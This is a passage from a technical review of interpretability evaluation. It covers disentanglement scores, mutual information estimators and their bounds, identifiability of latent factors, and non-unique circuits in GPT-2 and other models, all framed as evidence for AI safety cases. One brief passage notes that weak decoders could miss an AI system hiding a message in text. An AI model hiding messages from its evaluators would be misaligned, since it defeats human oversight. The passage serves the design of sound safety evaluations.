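| DCI modularity | partly | partly | fails | partly |
| MIG | fails | fails | fails | partly |

#### Correlated factors

Factors in real data are often correlated. In pictures of fruit, for example, color depends on the type of fruit. Suppose each of two codes equals its own factor plus half of the other. If the factors are independent, each code has a correlation of 0.89 with its own factor. If the factors have a correlation of 0.9 with each other, this correlation rises to 0.99, although the codes mix the factors in the same way as before. Joshi and colleagues prove that MCC approaches 1 for mixed codes as the correlation between factors approaches 1, and they measured values up to 0.97.

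DCI modularity has the opposite problem. It dropped to nearly zero even for moderately mixed codes, which makes them hard to distinguish from codes that contain no information. MIG was too low even for perfect codes. With five or more factors, it fell from about 0.8 to about 0.2 as the correlation between factors rose from 0 to 0.99. This follows from its formula, because when two factors are correlated, the code for one also carries information about the other, which narrows the gap that MIG measures.

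#### Lost factors

When the codes kept only one of ten independent factors, MCC stayed at 1 because it counts only the matched pairs, while R² correctly fell to about 0.1.

For DCI, Joshi and colleagues prove that modularity and compactness both approach 1 as the sample grows, however many independent factors are missing, provided that each remaining factor has its own code. Their overview shows perfect modularity with nine of ten factors lost. The proof assumes that a lost factor has almost no importance in the table and so drops out of the average. This may not happen if the evaluator rescales each factor's importances to add up to 1, as in the original DCI procedure. In their experiment with 1,000 examples, they describe DCI modularity as declining steadily as factors disappear. The perfect score is therefore a large-sample result that an evaluator may not see in practice. Either way,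 informativeness, rather than modularity, is the relevant score for showing that a representation contains a factor such as harmfulness.

MIG falls when factors disappear, since each lost factor contributes a gap of zero. With one of ten independent factors left, it can be at most 0.1. But MIG also falls when the missing factor is redundant. For example, voltage in an electrical circuit equals current times resistance, so codes for current and resistance already determine the voltage. All the scores fell when the missing factor depended on two others in this way. When it depended on just one other, MIG and InfoMEC still fell, but R² and DCI modularity did not. For a safety case, a score that is too low for this reason is less dangerous than one that stays at 1 after a real loss.

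#### Extra codes

For an encoder that mixed all the factors, DCI modularity rose from about 0.42 to about 0.80 as the number of codes per factor increased from 1.5 to 10, even though the codes were no less mixed. A likely reason is that a few of the many random mixtures lie close to a single factor, and the decoder relies on those. This matters for sparse autoencoders, which usually have far more features than an evaluator has labeled factors.

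By contrast, MCC fell from about 0.85 to about 0.65 as the number of codes jointly representing each factor rose from two to ten, although a decoder could still recover every factor. MIG and InfoMEC declined similarly.

#### Random codes

MCC reached 0.83 for codes that were pure noise when there was one code per factor and half as many codes as examples. In a small sample, some random codes correlate with a factor by chance, and MCC uses the best matches. With n examples and m codes, the expected MCC for noise is at least roughly √(2 ln m / n) when there are many more codes than factors.

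Joshi and colleagues conclude that MCC is unreliable when there is more than one code for every ten examples, and warn that evaluations of language models routinely exceed this ratio. But their formula depends much more on the number of examples than on the ratio. For a language model with 4,096 codes and 500 examples, it gives about 0.18, despite having eight codes per example. The effect disappears as the sample grows, so the value of 0.83 shows what can happen with very small samples and is not typical for language models.

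R² stayed near 0 for noise, while MIG and InfoMEC gave it scores clearly above 0 at moderate ratios of codes to examples. With 50 examples, neither MIG nor InfoMEC's modularity score produced a value. Joshi and colleagues recommend at least 500 examples for scores based on mutual information.

These scores also did poorly when each code was a smooth, reversible function of one factor. True mutual information doesn't change under reversible recoding, so that failure must come from how the scores estimate it. MIG was below 1 even for perfect codes and independent factors.

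The tests leave out categorical factors and encoders that add random noise. Language and harmfulness are usually categorical, so the exact numbers may not apply to them.

### Which disagreements are legitimate?

We should expect some disagreement, because modularity, compactness and informativeness are different properties. Sepliarskaia and colleagues give the example of rectangles that vary in length x and width y. The codes x, x², y and y³ are perfectly modular but not compact, so a modularity of 1 and a MIG of 0 are both correct.

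The number of codes can also make separate properties look alike. If there are as many codes as factors and the codes represent every factor, perfect modularity implies perfect compactness. Carbonneau and colleagues suggest that this link explains some of the correlations between scores for different properties. MIG and DCI modularity may therefore agree on one set of networks but disagree on a representation with thousands of codes.

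Scores can disagree even when they share a goal. Four copies of an angle get a compactness of 1.0, 0.4 or 0.0, depending on the score. MIG and SAP, which are both gap scores, also disagree in some results that Mahon and colleagues report for MPI3D, a set of images of a robot arm. The β-TCVAE was the best of six methods by MIG, with 0.171 against 0.086 for PartedVAE, but PartedVAE was the best by SAP, with 0.197 against 0.122. A developer who wants compact codes therefore gets a different answer depending on how the score measures the link between a code and a factor.

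### Choosing a score after seeing the results

A developer who can choose the score after seeing the results has a good chance of finding one that favors their method. In Mahon and colleagues' results for dSprites, four of the six methods came first on at least one score. The β-TCVAE led on MIG, FactorVAE led on SAP, and a version of PartedVAE trained with some labels led on a score for how little each code responds to other factors. The β-VAE lost the most accuracy when the researchers removed the code assigned to a factor, and a larger loss is better on that test.

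Besides choosing a score, the developer can pick the decoder, the number of bins, the factors to label and the seed. A variant of MIG that measures modularity also needs a threshold for which codes are meaningful enough to count. Carbonneau and colleagues warn that the same representation can get very different scores depending on that threshold.

For a score to count as evidence in a safety case, the developer should therefore name the property that the argument needs, and choose the score and its settings before seeing any results. Joshi and colleagues recommend publishing the score of a random encoder with the same numbers of codes, factors and examples, so that readers can see how much of the score could be due to chance. Results from several seeds would show how much the score depends on randomness in training.

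Carbonneau and colleagues also advise reporting every factor separately. An average MIG of 0.9 over ten factors could mean that nine factors have a perfect gap and the tenth, which might be harmfulness, has none.

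## How accurately can mutual information be estimated?

An evaluator who has chosen a score in advance still has to estimate it from a limited sample. A thousand prompts are enough to estimate it well for two yes-or-no variables, but for activations with thousands of dimensions, the result may depend more on the estimator than on the model.

### Counting in bins

The oldest way to estimate mutual information is to divide the range of a code into bins, count how often each bin occurs together with each value of the factor, and use these frequencies in place of the true probabilities. The result is called the plug-in estimate. Julka, Wang and Granitzer (2024) point out in *Towards an Improved Metric for Evaluating Disentangled Representations* that MIG and its relatives all work this way.

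The plug-in estimate is too high on average. In a finite sample, even unrelated variables line up slightly by chance, and the formula counts that as information. Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, derives the approximate size of the error for a bins, b factor values and N samples:

bias ≈ (a − 1)(b − 1) / (2N) nats

A nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms, and equals 1.44 bits. With 20 bins, 10 factor values and 1,000 samples, the bias is 19 × 9 / 2,000 = 0.086 nats, or 0.12 bits, so a code of pure noise would seem to carry 0.12 bits about the factor. With 500 samples, the minimum that Joshi and colleagues recommend, it would seem to carry 0.25 bits. For the weapon flag and the refusals, which have two values each, the bias at 1,000 prompts is only 0.0007 bits.

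MIG subtracts one mutual information estimate from another, so the bias largely cancels if both codes fill the same number of bins. It doesn't cancel if one code fills 20 bins and the other fills two, which can happen when a feature is usually off. With 1,000 samples and ten equally common factor values, that mismatch alone can shift MIG by 0.035, which is as large as AlignSAE's MIG on its harder task.

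Evaluators can subtract the expected bias. They can also test whether an estimate exceeds what chance would produce. For unrelated variables, 2N times the plug-in estimate in nats approximately follows a chi-square distribution. In the example with 20 bins, unrelated variables would typically produce estimates between 0.11 and 0.14 bits, so a measured value of 0.2 bits would be good evidence of a real relationship. Bâ considers subtracting the bias optional with 500 or more samples, but that advice comes from simulations with small tables, such as three age groups by four classes of insurance claim.

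The correction works only if every possible response occurs many times, as *Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities* (2015) explains. Some studies of language models can meet this condition. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) could easily generate far more samples than it had categories, so its errors were very small.

*Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) gives an example where the condition fails. A ReLU network, a common type of neural network, divides its possible inputs into regions and computes a simple linear function within each. The paper used these regions as bins and estimated how much information they carry about the correct label. In larger networks, almost every test input fell into a region of its own. The region then determines the label within the sample, so the estimate equals the label's full entropy whatever the network has learned.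 The standard correction subtracted several bits too much and gave negative values, while three more refined corrections left the estimate within 0.07 bits of the maximum.

The same researchers trained a network on shuffled labels. It classified only 15.9% of test inputs correctly, close to chance for seven classes, but its regions still scored 2.43 of a possible 2.64 bits about the true labels. They attribute the high score to the tendency of neighboring inputs to share a class, which makes any fine division of the inputs correlate with the classes. A shuffled-label control like this would be useful alongside any high score computed from fine bins.

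### Neighbors, critics and generative models

Nearest-neighbor estimators avoid fixed bins. The best-known is KSG, named after Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger. For each sample, it finds the distance to the k-th closest sample when E and Y are considered together. It then counts the samples within that distance on E alone, n_E, and on Y alone, n_Y. The estimate is roughly the average of

log(k N / (n_E n_Y))

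If the variables are unrelated, samples that are close on E are usually far apart on Y, so the distance is long and both counts are large. If they are closely related, the counts are small and the estimate is high.

Julka and colleagues compared binning with KSG on codes that were each a smooth, reversible function of one factor, so the true MIG was always 1. As they made the function steeper, the binned MIG declined, probably because most samples crowded into a few bins. The MIG computed with KSG stayed stable up to steeper functions, then also declined.

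The two methods can also give different estimates for real networks. In the ReLU study's small networks trained on handwritten digits, KSG gave 2.7 to 2.8 bits about the digit at all three layers. Binning stayed close to the regions' estimate, which rose from about 0.95 bits at the first layer to about 2.0 at the third. The true information can't rise, by the data processing inequality, because each layer is computed from the one before. The increase in the binned values therefore reflects how well the digits separate into different bins, rather than how much information the layer holds.

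Variational estimators train a neural network, called a critic, to distinguish real pairs of E and Y from pairs that the evaluator has shuffled. The critic T gives each pair a number. One such method, MINE, relies on this inequality:

I(E;Y) ≥ average of T over real pairs − log(average of e^T over shuffled pairs)

Training maximizes the right-hand side. The second average is unreliable because a few very rare pairs can dominate it. An event with probability 1/N has at least a one-in-four chance of never occurring in N samples, so an evaluator can easily miss the pairs that would have lowered the estimate.

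InfoNCE, another variational method, gives the critic one value of E and K candidates for Y, and scores how well it picks the right one. Even a perfect critic only picks one of K candidates, so the estimate can't exceed log K. With 1,024 candidates the limit is 10 bits, so an explanation that carries 10 bits can score the same as one that carries 100. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (Ozair, Lynch and colleagues, 2019) describes the same problem in training. When a network learns by picking the right video frame out of a batch, recognizing a few objects is often enough, so its representation may leave out the rest.

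Generative estimators instead learn the probability distributions. MINDE does this with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from data and used in many image generators. It compares how the network denoises E with and without Y as an input. The larger the difference, summed over all noise levels, the more information Y carries about E.

### Testing estimators on known answers

Foresti and colleagues compared the three families on data with known mutual information. They started with pairs of variables whose mutual information has a known formula, then applied reversible functions, which make the data more complicated but leave the mutual information unchanged. They also randomly paired real images of the same digit. The two images share only the digit's identity, so with ten equally common digits their mutual information is ln 10, or 2.3 nats.

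The table shows errors in nats. The first two columns of results are for photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard set, that another network had compressed to 16 numbers each. The last column is for raw pixels of handwritten digits.

| Estimator | Family | Photographs, true value 0 | Photographs, true value 2.3 | Digits, true value 2.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KSG | Nearest neighbors | 0.00 | 0.00 | too slow |
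| WKL | Nearest neighbors | 0.00 | 2.30 | too slow |
| MINE | Variational | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| NWJ | Variational | 0.00 | 0.02 | 1.36 |
| InfoNCE | Variational | 0.00 | 0.01 | too slow |
| MINDE-C | Generative | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.51 |
| MINDE-J | Generative | 4.06 | 6.50 | numerical failure |

KSG was almost exact on the compressed photographs. WKL, from the same family, had an error equal to the true value each time, as if it always returned zero. MINDE-J was off by 4 nats even when the images shared no information.

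Foresti and colleagues conclude that there is "no universal winner" among estimators. Nearest-neighbor methods did best on data with few dimensions and needed the least computation. Variational methods needed only about 500 samples when mutual information was low, but couldn't reach high values. Generative methods did best with high values and many dimensions, but needed the most data. Even so, on 64-dimensional variables with a true value of 128 nats, the generative method MINDE-C recovered about 100 nats when the variables followed a normal distribution, but only about 50 after a reversible rescaling that made each coordinate uniform.

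Compressing the data first helped a great deal, even for neural estimators. By the data processing inequality, compression cannot increase mutual information, so someone scoring an explanation can treat an accurate estimate for the compressed data as a lower bound for the original data, but not as an upper bound.

### The logarithmic limit

All the estimators had trouble when mutual information was high. Foresti and colleagues illustrate one reason with an example in which X is a random number between 0 and 1 and Y records which of n equal intervals X falls into. The mutual information is log n, but it takes at least n samples to see every interval once. The number of samples needed therefore grows exponentially with the mutual information, doubling with each additional bit, and 20 bits require at least a million.

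Limited numerical precision adds to the problem. Two normally distributed variables with a correlation of 0.999999 share only about 6.6 nats (9.5 bits) of information. At higher correlations, tiny errors in the correlation cause large errors in the mutual information estimate.

McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved a limit that no estimator can avoid. It concerns procedures that turn N samples into a guaranteed minimum. The guarantee has to be distribution-free, meaning that whatever the true distribution is, the reported number must be no higher than the true mutual information at least 99% of the time. For any such procedure and any N of 50 or more, the reported number will be at most

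2 ln N + 5 nats

with a probability of at least 96%.

The proof considers a variable with a vast number of rare values, where N samples are very unlikely to include any of them twice. Replacing these values with a much smaller set, of the order of N² values, still leaves repeats unlikely, so samples from the two variables have the same pattern of repeats. But the second variable has an entropy of only about 2 ln N nats plus a constant, and mutual information can't exceed entropy. A procedure that reported more than this for the first variable would also do so for the second, which would break its guarantee.

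With a million samples, the formula gives 33 nats, or 47 bits. A related theorem in the same paper covers the case where the evaluator knows exactly one of the two distributions being compared. Its limit is ln N, or about 20 bits for a million samples. Both limits grow only with the logarithm of the sample size. To certify 100 bits, an evaluator would need at least 90 trillion samples, even under the higher limit.

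This limit matters for explanations of rich behavior. The exact wording of a long reply or a full set of activations may have hundreds of bits of entropy, and no realistic test set can certify, without further assumptions, that an explanation captures that much. The limit is irrelevant when Y is only whether the model refuses or answers, because that has at most one bit of entropy. It is also irrelevant for a factor with ten values, which has at most 3.3 bits.

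The theorem limits what an evaluator can guarantee, but an estimate above that limit may still be correct. McAllester and Stratos propose estimating large values as the difference between two entropies, each measured by how well a trained model predicts the data. This worked better than the variational bounds in their synthetic tests. But on average, each measurement is at least as high as the true entropy, so the difference between them may be too high or too low.

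They also found an error in the published proof that MINE needs only a moderate number of samples. Julka and colleagues chose MINE for their own disentanglement score partly because it converges in theory. Their experiments still support using it for a few simple factors, where the mutual information is low.

### Activations of deterministic networks

Some mutual information values are uninformative even with unlimited data. Suppose an explanation consists of continuous activations and an evaluator wants to know how much it reveals about the input, I(X;E). Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, show that for a deterministic network with smooth, strictly increasing activation functions, this value is infinite if the inputs vary continuously. If the inputs come from a finite list, it equals their entropy for almost any setting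 of the weights, because different inputs produce different activations. Activations that differ only in the thousandth decimal place still count as fully distinct.

In the well-known paper *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017), Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained a small network on a task with 4,096 possible inputs. They divided each neuron's output range into 30 equal intervals and used the binned values to estimate the mutual information between the inputs and each layer. The estimate fell during part of the training, and they concluded that the network was compressing its inputs. The true value was 12 bits throughout, so the fall was a product of the binning.

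Goldfeld and colleagues repeated the calculation with different bin sizes. The curves approached the constant 12 bits with small bins, but rose and fell with larger ones. The researchers concluded that the binned estimates tracked clustering, because more inputs of the same class share a bin as they move closer together. Clustering is a real property of the network, but the bin size affects how much of it the estimates reflect. In a larger network with 10,000 test images, even two bins per neuron gave nearly every image a unique pattern.

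One remedy is to add random noise to the activations, so that very small differences no longer count. The mutual information is then finite and changes as the network learns. A digit classifier made about 50 errors with or without a little noise, but about 2,200 with a large amount. The result depends on the noise level, so an evaluator has to report that level with the score. Estimation is still difficult with noise. For a network with at most 12 numbers per layer, the theoretical guarantee required 4 billion samples for an error of about 0.8 nats. Goldfeld and colleagues used 4 million after checking that more made no difference.

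Researchers can also study networks that store each activation with low precision. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) shows that they can then calculate the mutual information on a given data set exactly, and that the result is not trivial. For ordinary deterministic networks, the review *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020) calls estimating the information between input and activations "problematic, if not futile".

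Estimating I(E;Y) is safer when Y has few values, because I(E;Y) can't exceed H(Y). But the result can still be uninformative, because activations that differ for every prompt get a perfect score of 1, just as the full printout of a model's internal states did.

### A guaranteed minimum from a decoder

For behavior with few possible values, there is a simpler approach that comes with a guarantee. The evaluator trains a decoder that takes the explanation E and assigns a probability q(y|E) to each possible behavior. Its loss on a given prompt is −log₂ q(y|E) for the behavior y that actually occurred. The average of this loss is the cross-entropy, and it splits into two parts:

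cross-entropy = H(Y|E) + penalty for wrong probabilities

The penalty is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the decoder's. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the decoder's probabilities are exactly right. The cross-entropy is therefore at least H(Y|E). Since I(E;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|E), it follows that

I(E;Y) ≥ H(Y) − cross-entropy

In the refusal example, a decoder that predicts the true refusal rates, 80% with the weapon flag and 20% without, has a cross-entropy of 0.72 bits, so the bound is 0.28 bits, which is the true mutual information. An overconfident decoder that predicts 95% and 5% has a cross-entropy of 0.92 bits and gives a bound of only 0.08 bits. At 99% and 1%, the bound is negative, which is still valid but no longer useful.

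The evaluator has to measure the loss on held-out prompts, which were not used to train the decoder, because the decoder could memorize which explanation went with which behavior in training and reach a loss of 0 even for meaningless explanations. On held-out prompts, the loss is an ordinary average, so standard statistics apply. With 1,000 of them and the well-calibrated decoder, the evaluator can claim with 95% confidence that the weapon flag carries at least about 0.24 bits, if H(Y) is known. If the evaluator has to estimate H(Y) from the same kind of data, the plug-in estimate is slightly too low on average, which makes the bound more cautious.

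The logarithmic limit still applies to this approach, because it needs a value for H(Y). That value is easy to get when Y is whether the model refuses, but when Y is the wording of a long reply, H(Y) is itself too large to certify from any realistic sample.

A low loss shows that the information is present, but a high loss may mean either that the information is absent or that the decoder is too weak to find it. A linear decoder gets nothing about French from the scrambled pair of flags, although the pair determines the answer. A failed decoder is therefore weak evidence for the claim in a safety case that some activations contain no information about a planned deception. Counting the values an explanation can take gives a simple upper bound on its information. An explanation with only eight possible values carries at most 3 bits about anything. Activations can take so many values that this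 method gives a bound far too high to be useful.

### Making the decoder part of the definition

The usable information that Xu and colleagues propose turns this weakness into part of the measure. The evaluator first chooses a family V of decoders, such as all linear ones. H_V(Y|E) is the lowest cross-entropy that any decoder in the family can reach with the explanation, and H_V(Y) is the lowest it can reach without it. Usable information is the difference:

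I_V(E→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|E)

If V contains every possible decoder, this quantity equals mutual information. If V contains only linear predictors with normally distributed error of fixed variance, it equals the variance in Y that a linear regression explains, up to a constant factor. Some familiar scores are therefore special cases of this quantity, each with a different choice of V.

Xu and colleagues prove that, for a family of decoders that isn't too flexible, the estimate approaches the true value as the sample size N grows, with an error that typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. The guarantee limits both overestimates and underestimates, so a low score shows that no decoder in the family can do much better. The proof assumes that the evaluator has found the best decoder for the sample, which is realistic for linear decoders but less so for large neural networks. The guarantee can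 also be loose. If the decoder's log-probabilities can range over ±5 nats, one term of the error bound is 0.86 nats at 1,000 samples and 95% confidence, which is more than the total entropy of whether a model refuses.

Usable information doesn't always satisfy the data processing inequality. It also isn't symmetric, because Y may be easy to compute from E while E is hard to recover from Y. A value means little unless the evaluator states which family of predictors was used.

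The right family of decoders depends on what the score is for. It should contain only decoders about as capable as human reviewers if the score is meant to show whether those reviewers can predict a model's refusals from an explanation. That family is too weak to test whether another AI system could pick up a hidden message in the same text, and a score near zero would be falsely reassuring.

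## Does a high score single out one explanation?

More data reduces estimation error, but some questions stay open however much data an evaluator has. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions allow only one answer, up to harmless changes such as reordering. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) gives the example of a simulated coin. A computer draws a number from a normal distribution and reports heads if the number is zero or more. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio of the distribution's mean to its standard deviation. It is 84% whether both are 1 or both are 2, so an evaluator can't distinguish the two cases from any number of tosses.

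Explanations have the same problem when a different explanation would have scored just as high.

### Rotating two factors

Suppose two independent factors, v1 and v2, each follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and a network has two codes that copy them exactly. With the factors sorted into bins, the mutual information gap is 1. Now rotate the codes by 45 degrees:

c1 = (v1 + v2) / √2

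c2 = (v2 − v1) / √2

The new codes are also independent and normal with variance 1. If we plot many inputs with one code on each axis, the points form a round cloud, which looks the same after any rotation. Rotating the new codes back recovers the original ones, so the two codes together carry exactly as much information about the factors as before.

Taken one at a time, the codes are much worse. Each now has an absolute correlation of 0.71 with each factor. Two normal variables with correlation ρ share −½ log₂(1 − ρ²) bits, so each code shares 0.5 bits with each factor, and the gap falls from 1 to 0. A linear decoder relies equally on both codes, so DCI modularity and compactness also fall from 1 to 0, while informativeness stays perfect. After a rotation of only 30 degrees, one code would carry 1 bit about a factor and the other 0.21 bits. Changing the angle can give the gap any value from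 0 to 1 without changing how the cloud looks.

The scrambled pair of flags works the same way for yes-or-no variables. If "mentions a weapon" and "written in French" are independent and each is true of half the prompts, then the scrambled flag and the weapon flag are also independent, and each is true of half the prompts.

Only an evaluator who knows v1 and v2 can detect the rotation, by seeing that the gap disappears. Suppose the true factors are v1 and v2 in one world and the rotated pair in another, with the same data and network codes in both. A score computed only from the data and the codes must be the same in both worlds, even though each code captures a single factor in one world and mixes both factors in the other.

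### The impossibility theorem

Locatello and colleagues proved that this problem isn't limited to normal distributions. Suppose the data come from two or more independent, continuous factors. Their theorem states that infinitely many reversible functions turn these factors into new ones that have the same joint distribution, but in which every new factor depends on every old one. The proof builds such a function in four steps:

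1. Replace each factor's value with its percentile, which gives numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each percentile with the value at that percentile of a standard normal distribution. The factors now form a round cloud.
3. Rotate the cloud so that every new coordinate mixes all the old ones. The distribution stays the same.
4. Undo step 2 and then step 1.

For two factors that are already spread evenly between 0 and 1, a 45-degree rotation in step 3 turns the pair (0.9, 0.5) into (0.82, 0.18). Steps 1, 2 and 4 reversibly recode one number at a time, so they don't affect mutual information. Each new factor still shares half a bit with each old one.

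Since the function is reversible, a process that starts from the new factors can produce exactly the same data, so a method that learns only from the data can't identify the real factors. If its codes match the old factors perfectly, they are completely mixed with respect to the new ones.

*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* traces the underlying problem to a construction that Darmois published in 1952 and that Hyvärinen and Pajunen generalized in 1999. For any two variables, the construction produces a third that is independent of the first and, together with it, determines the second. For example, a person's weight percentile among people of the same height is independent of height, because at every height the percentiles run evenly from 0 to 100. Height and this percentile together determine weight, so they could pass for the two independent factors behind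 the data, but so could weight and the height percentile among people of the same weight. Independence alone gives no reason to prefer either pair. Locatello and colleagues showed explicitly how to construct factors that are completely mixed with the original ones.

Showing that codes are independent therefore doesn't show that they match real factors. In experiments by Locatello and colleagues, training often didn't make the codes' average values, which researchers normally use as the representation, independent. Stronger penalties generally made randomly sampled codes less correlated but made the average values more correlated. Locatello and colleagues also found no reliable way to identify the good networks without labels.

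The theorem assumes independent factors, though Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent ones. It doesn't rule out success in practice, because real data may have structure that a method can exploit. But then the claim that the codes match the factors depends on assumptions about that structure, which the developer has to state and defend.

### Assumptions that restore uniqueness

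For linear mixtures, the factors can be recovered up to their order and scale if they are independent and at most one of them is normally distributed. For example, two independent factors spread evenly between 0 and 1 fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond, in which an extreme value of one coordinate restricts the other to a narrow range. The rotated codes are therefore dependent, which distinguishes them from the original factors. Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this difference to separate mixed signals. If the mixing can be nonlinear, the theorem applies again and these conditions are no longer enough to recover the factors.

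A common remedy for nonlinear mixing is an auxiliary variable, an extra observed variable that changes how the factors are distributed. It could be the time of a measurement or the person it came from. Suppose v1 and v2 both have variance 1 in one group of inputs, but v1 has variance 4 in a second group. The rotated codes are uncorrelated in the first group but have a correlation of −0.6 in the second. Only the unrotated codes are independent in both groups. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, 2018) proved that this idea works for general nonlinear mixing if the auxiliary variable changes the factors enough. The paper's method trains a network to distinguish real pairs of data and auxiliary variable from pairs with a randomized auxiliary variable.

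A standard proof of these guarantees requires more groups than factors, and it shows only that each factor can be recovered up to some function of its value. In the simplest models that function is the square, so the factor's sign is lost. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) points out that two leading guarantees of this kind hold only as the sample grows without limit, and don't specify how many samples are enough in practice.

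Researchers can instead restrict how the factors produce the data, for example by assuming that each factor influences only a few of the observed variables. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) proves uniqueness under such restrictions without any auxiliary variable. A sparse autoencoder limits how many features are active at a time, which is a different restriction, so the proof doesn't automatically cover its features.

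Concept labels are the most direct solution because they identify the factors. But if an evaluator has labels for only two of ten factors, the codes for the other eight can still rotate among themselves without changing any score computed from the labels.

### Concepts in a trained network

Labels are expensive, so many methods search a trained network for concepts without them. *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (Leemann, Kirchhof et al., 2022) works out when such a search is certain to find the right concepts. The paper assumes that a few true components, such as a bird's wingspan and beak length, determine each image. A trained network turns the image into a list of numbers, called its embedding. A method identifies the components if it is guaranteed to find directions in the embedding that match them one to one, apart from order and scale.

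All their results assume that each component corresponds to some direction in the embedding. They prove uniqueness under four sets of further conditions.

| Method | Condition on the components | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | Uncorrelated, with unequal variances | Their directions in the embedding are perpendicular |
| ICA | Independent, at most one normally distributed | None |
| DMA | None | Each component affects different pixels |
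| IMA | None | Components change the image in perpendicular ways, with relative strengths that vary between images |

Principal component analysis (PCA) is a standard way to find uncorrelated directions. Leemann and colleagues introduced the last two methods, disjoint mechanism analysis (DMA) and independent mechanism analysis (IMA), because real concepts are often correlated. Both methods also require the network to ignore any change in the image that the components don't cause. Leemann and colleagues illustrate the condition on relative strengths with the sky. If "left sky" and "right sky" always affect the image equally strongly, a method could just as well divide the sky into upper and lower halves.

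The conditions matter in practice. On artificial images in which every component changed different pixels but their relative strengths never varied, DMA recovered the components perfectly and IMA failed. On images of a single bar that changed in color, width and position, only IMA succeeded. In a classifier trained on pictures of simple shapes, ICA had a DCI score of 0.65 and DMA had 0.37 when the components were uncorrelated. When two of the components were correlated, ICA scored 0.31 and DMA scored 0.39.

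Leemann and colleagues could make these comparisons because they knew the true components. They couldn't compute a DCI score for a network trained on bird photographs, so they matched the concepts to human annotations instead and found, for example, a direction that ran from mostly black birds to white ones. They acknowledge that most real applications don't strictly meet their conditions. DMA's condition also concerns pixels, and it isn't obvious what would replace it for text.

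They note that ConceptSHAP, Yeh and colleagues' method, has no such guarantee. Its completeness score doesn't provide one either. Without the step that sets weak matches to zero, rotating a set of concept directions doesn't change its completeness, because the best possible decoder can undo the rotation. So even a completeness of 1 doesn't establish whether "darkness" is one of the concepts or a mixture of two.

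### Circuits in small networks

Much research on language models looks for circuits rather than concepts. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that accounts for a behavior. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the usual criteria for a good circuit leave only one candidate, using networks small enough to check every possibility.

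Méloux and colleagues studied a network that computed XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They ran every possible circuit on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. On average, they found 536 consistent ways per circuit to interpret its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR. These interpretations can describe different procedures that give the same outputs, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

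They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate procedures and searching for groups of neurons that might carry them out. A group passed if changing its activity always affected the output as the procedure predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each procedure. This test is stricter than comparing outputs, but it didn't single out one explanation either.

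When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates. Preferring the smallest circuit didn't narrow the choice to one. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

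Méloux and colleagues say these toy networks differ drastically from language models, but they argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at a larger scale should explain why.

### Circuits in language models

Chen, Jin and colleagues (*All Circuits Lead to Rome*, 2026) found the same problem in GPT-2. They used a common test in which the model completes sentences such as "After Anna and Tom had lunch, Tom gave the bill to" with the right name, here Anna. They found one circuit that did this task without the rest of the model, then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's connections.

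The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, out of roughly 32,500 in the model. Both chose the right name every time, but they shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of those in either circuit. With the first circuit's connections removed, the model was right 46% of the time, no better than guessing, and removing the second's gave almost the same result. Someone who had found only one of the circuits could easily have taken it for the only mechanism behind the behavior. Chen, Jin and colleagues still consider both circuits meaningful, but as two of many ways the model can do the task.

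In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) studied individual neurons in newer models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. The study used two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The intermediate answer is Simba, and the final answer is Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activity with the values they had when the model was asked only for the intermediate answer. This made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases across three models, while replacing 12 random neurons never did.

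Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each selected group of 12 neurons. Often a few neurons were enough to change the answer. In 17 of 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it (3 of 10 cases for Qwen, 7 of 10 for Llama and 7 of 8 for Gemma). Such alternatives existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had only weakly preferred the right answer, but in 4 of the 13 where it had been more confident. Yavuz chose the cutoff between these two groups after seeing some of the data, so this pattern needs a separate test. The models were small, with up to 1.7 billion parameters. The search covered only subsets of the 12 selected neurons, so there may be alternatives involving other neurons in the cases where it found none.

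In another experiment, Yavuz set 12 selected neurons to zero while a smaller Qwen model answered questions about capital cities. The model's preference for the right answer fell by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But the selected neurons had nearly the same activity for every question, and swapping in their values from other questions changed almost nothing. The model's preference depended on these neurons being active, but there was no sign that it used them to tell one capital from another. A large effect on the output therefore doesn't show that a component carries information about the question.

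### Disagreement between defensible analyses

A company that publishes a circuit usually reports the result of one analysis. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how much the conclusion depends on choices that competent analysts could make differently. The study used GPT-2 small and the same name-completion task as Chen, Jin and colleagues, and varied seven choices, including how to search for a circuit, how to disable the rest of the model, and which metric to use for setting the circuit's size. Every option came from published software.

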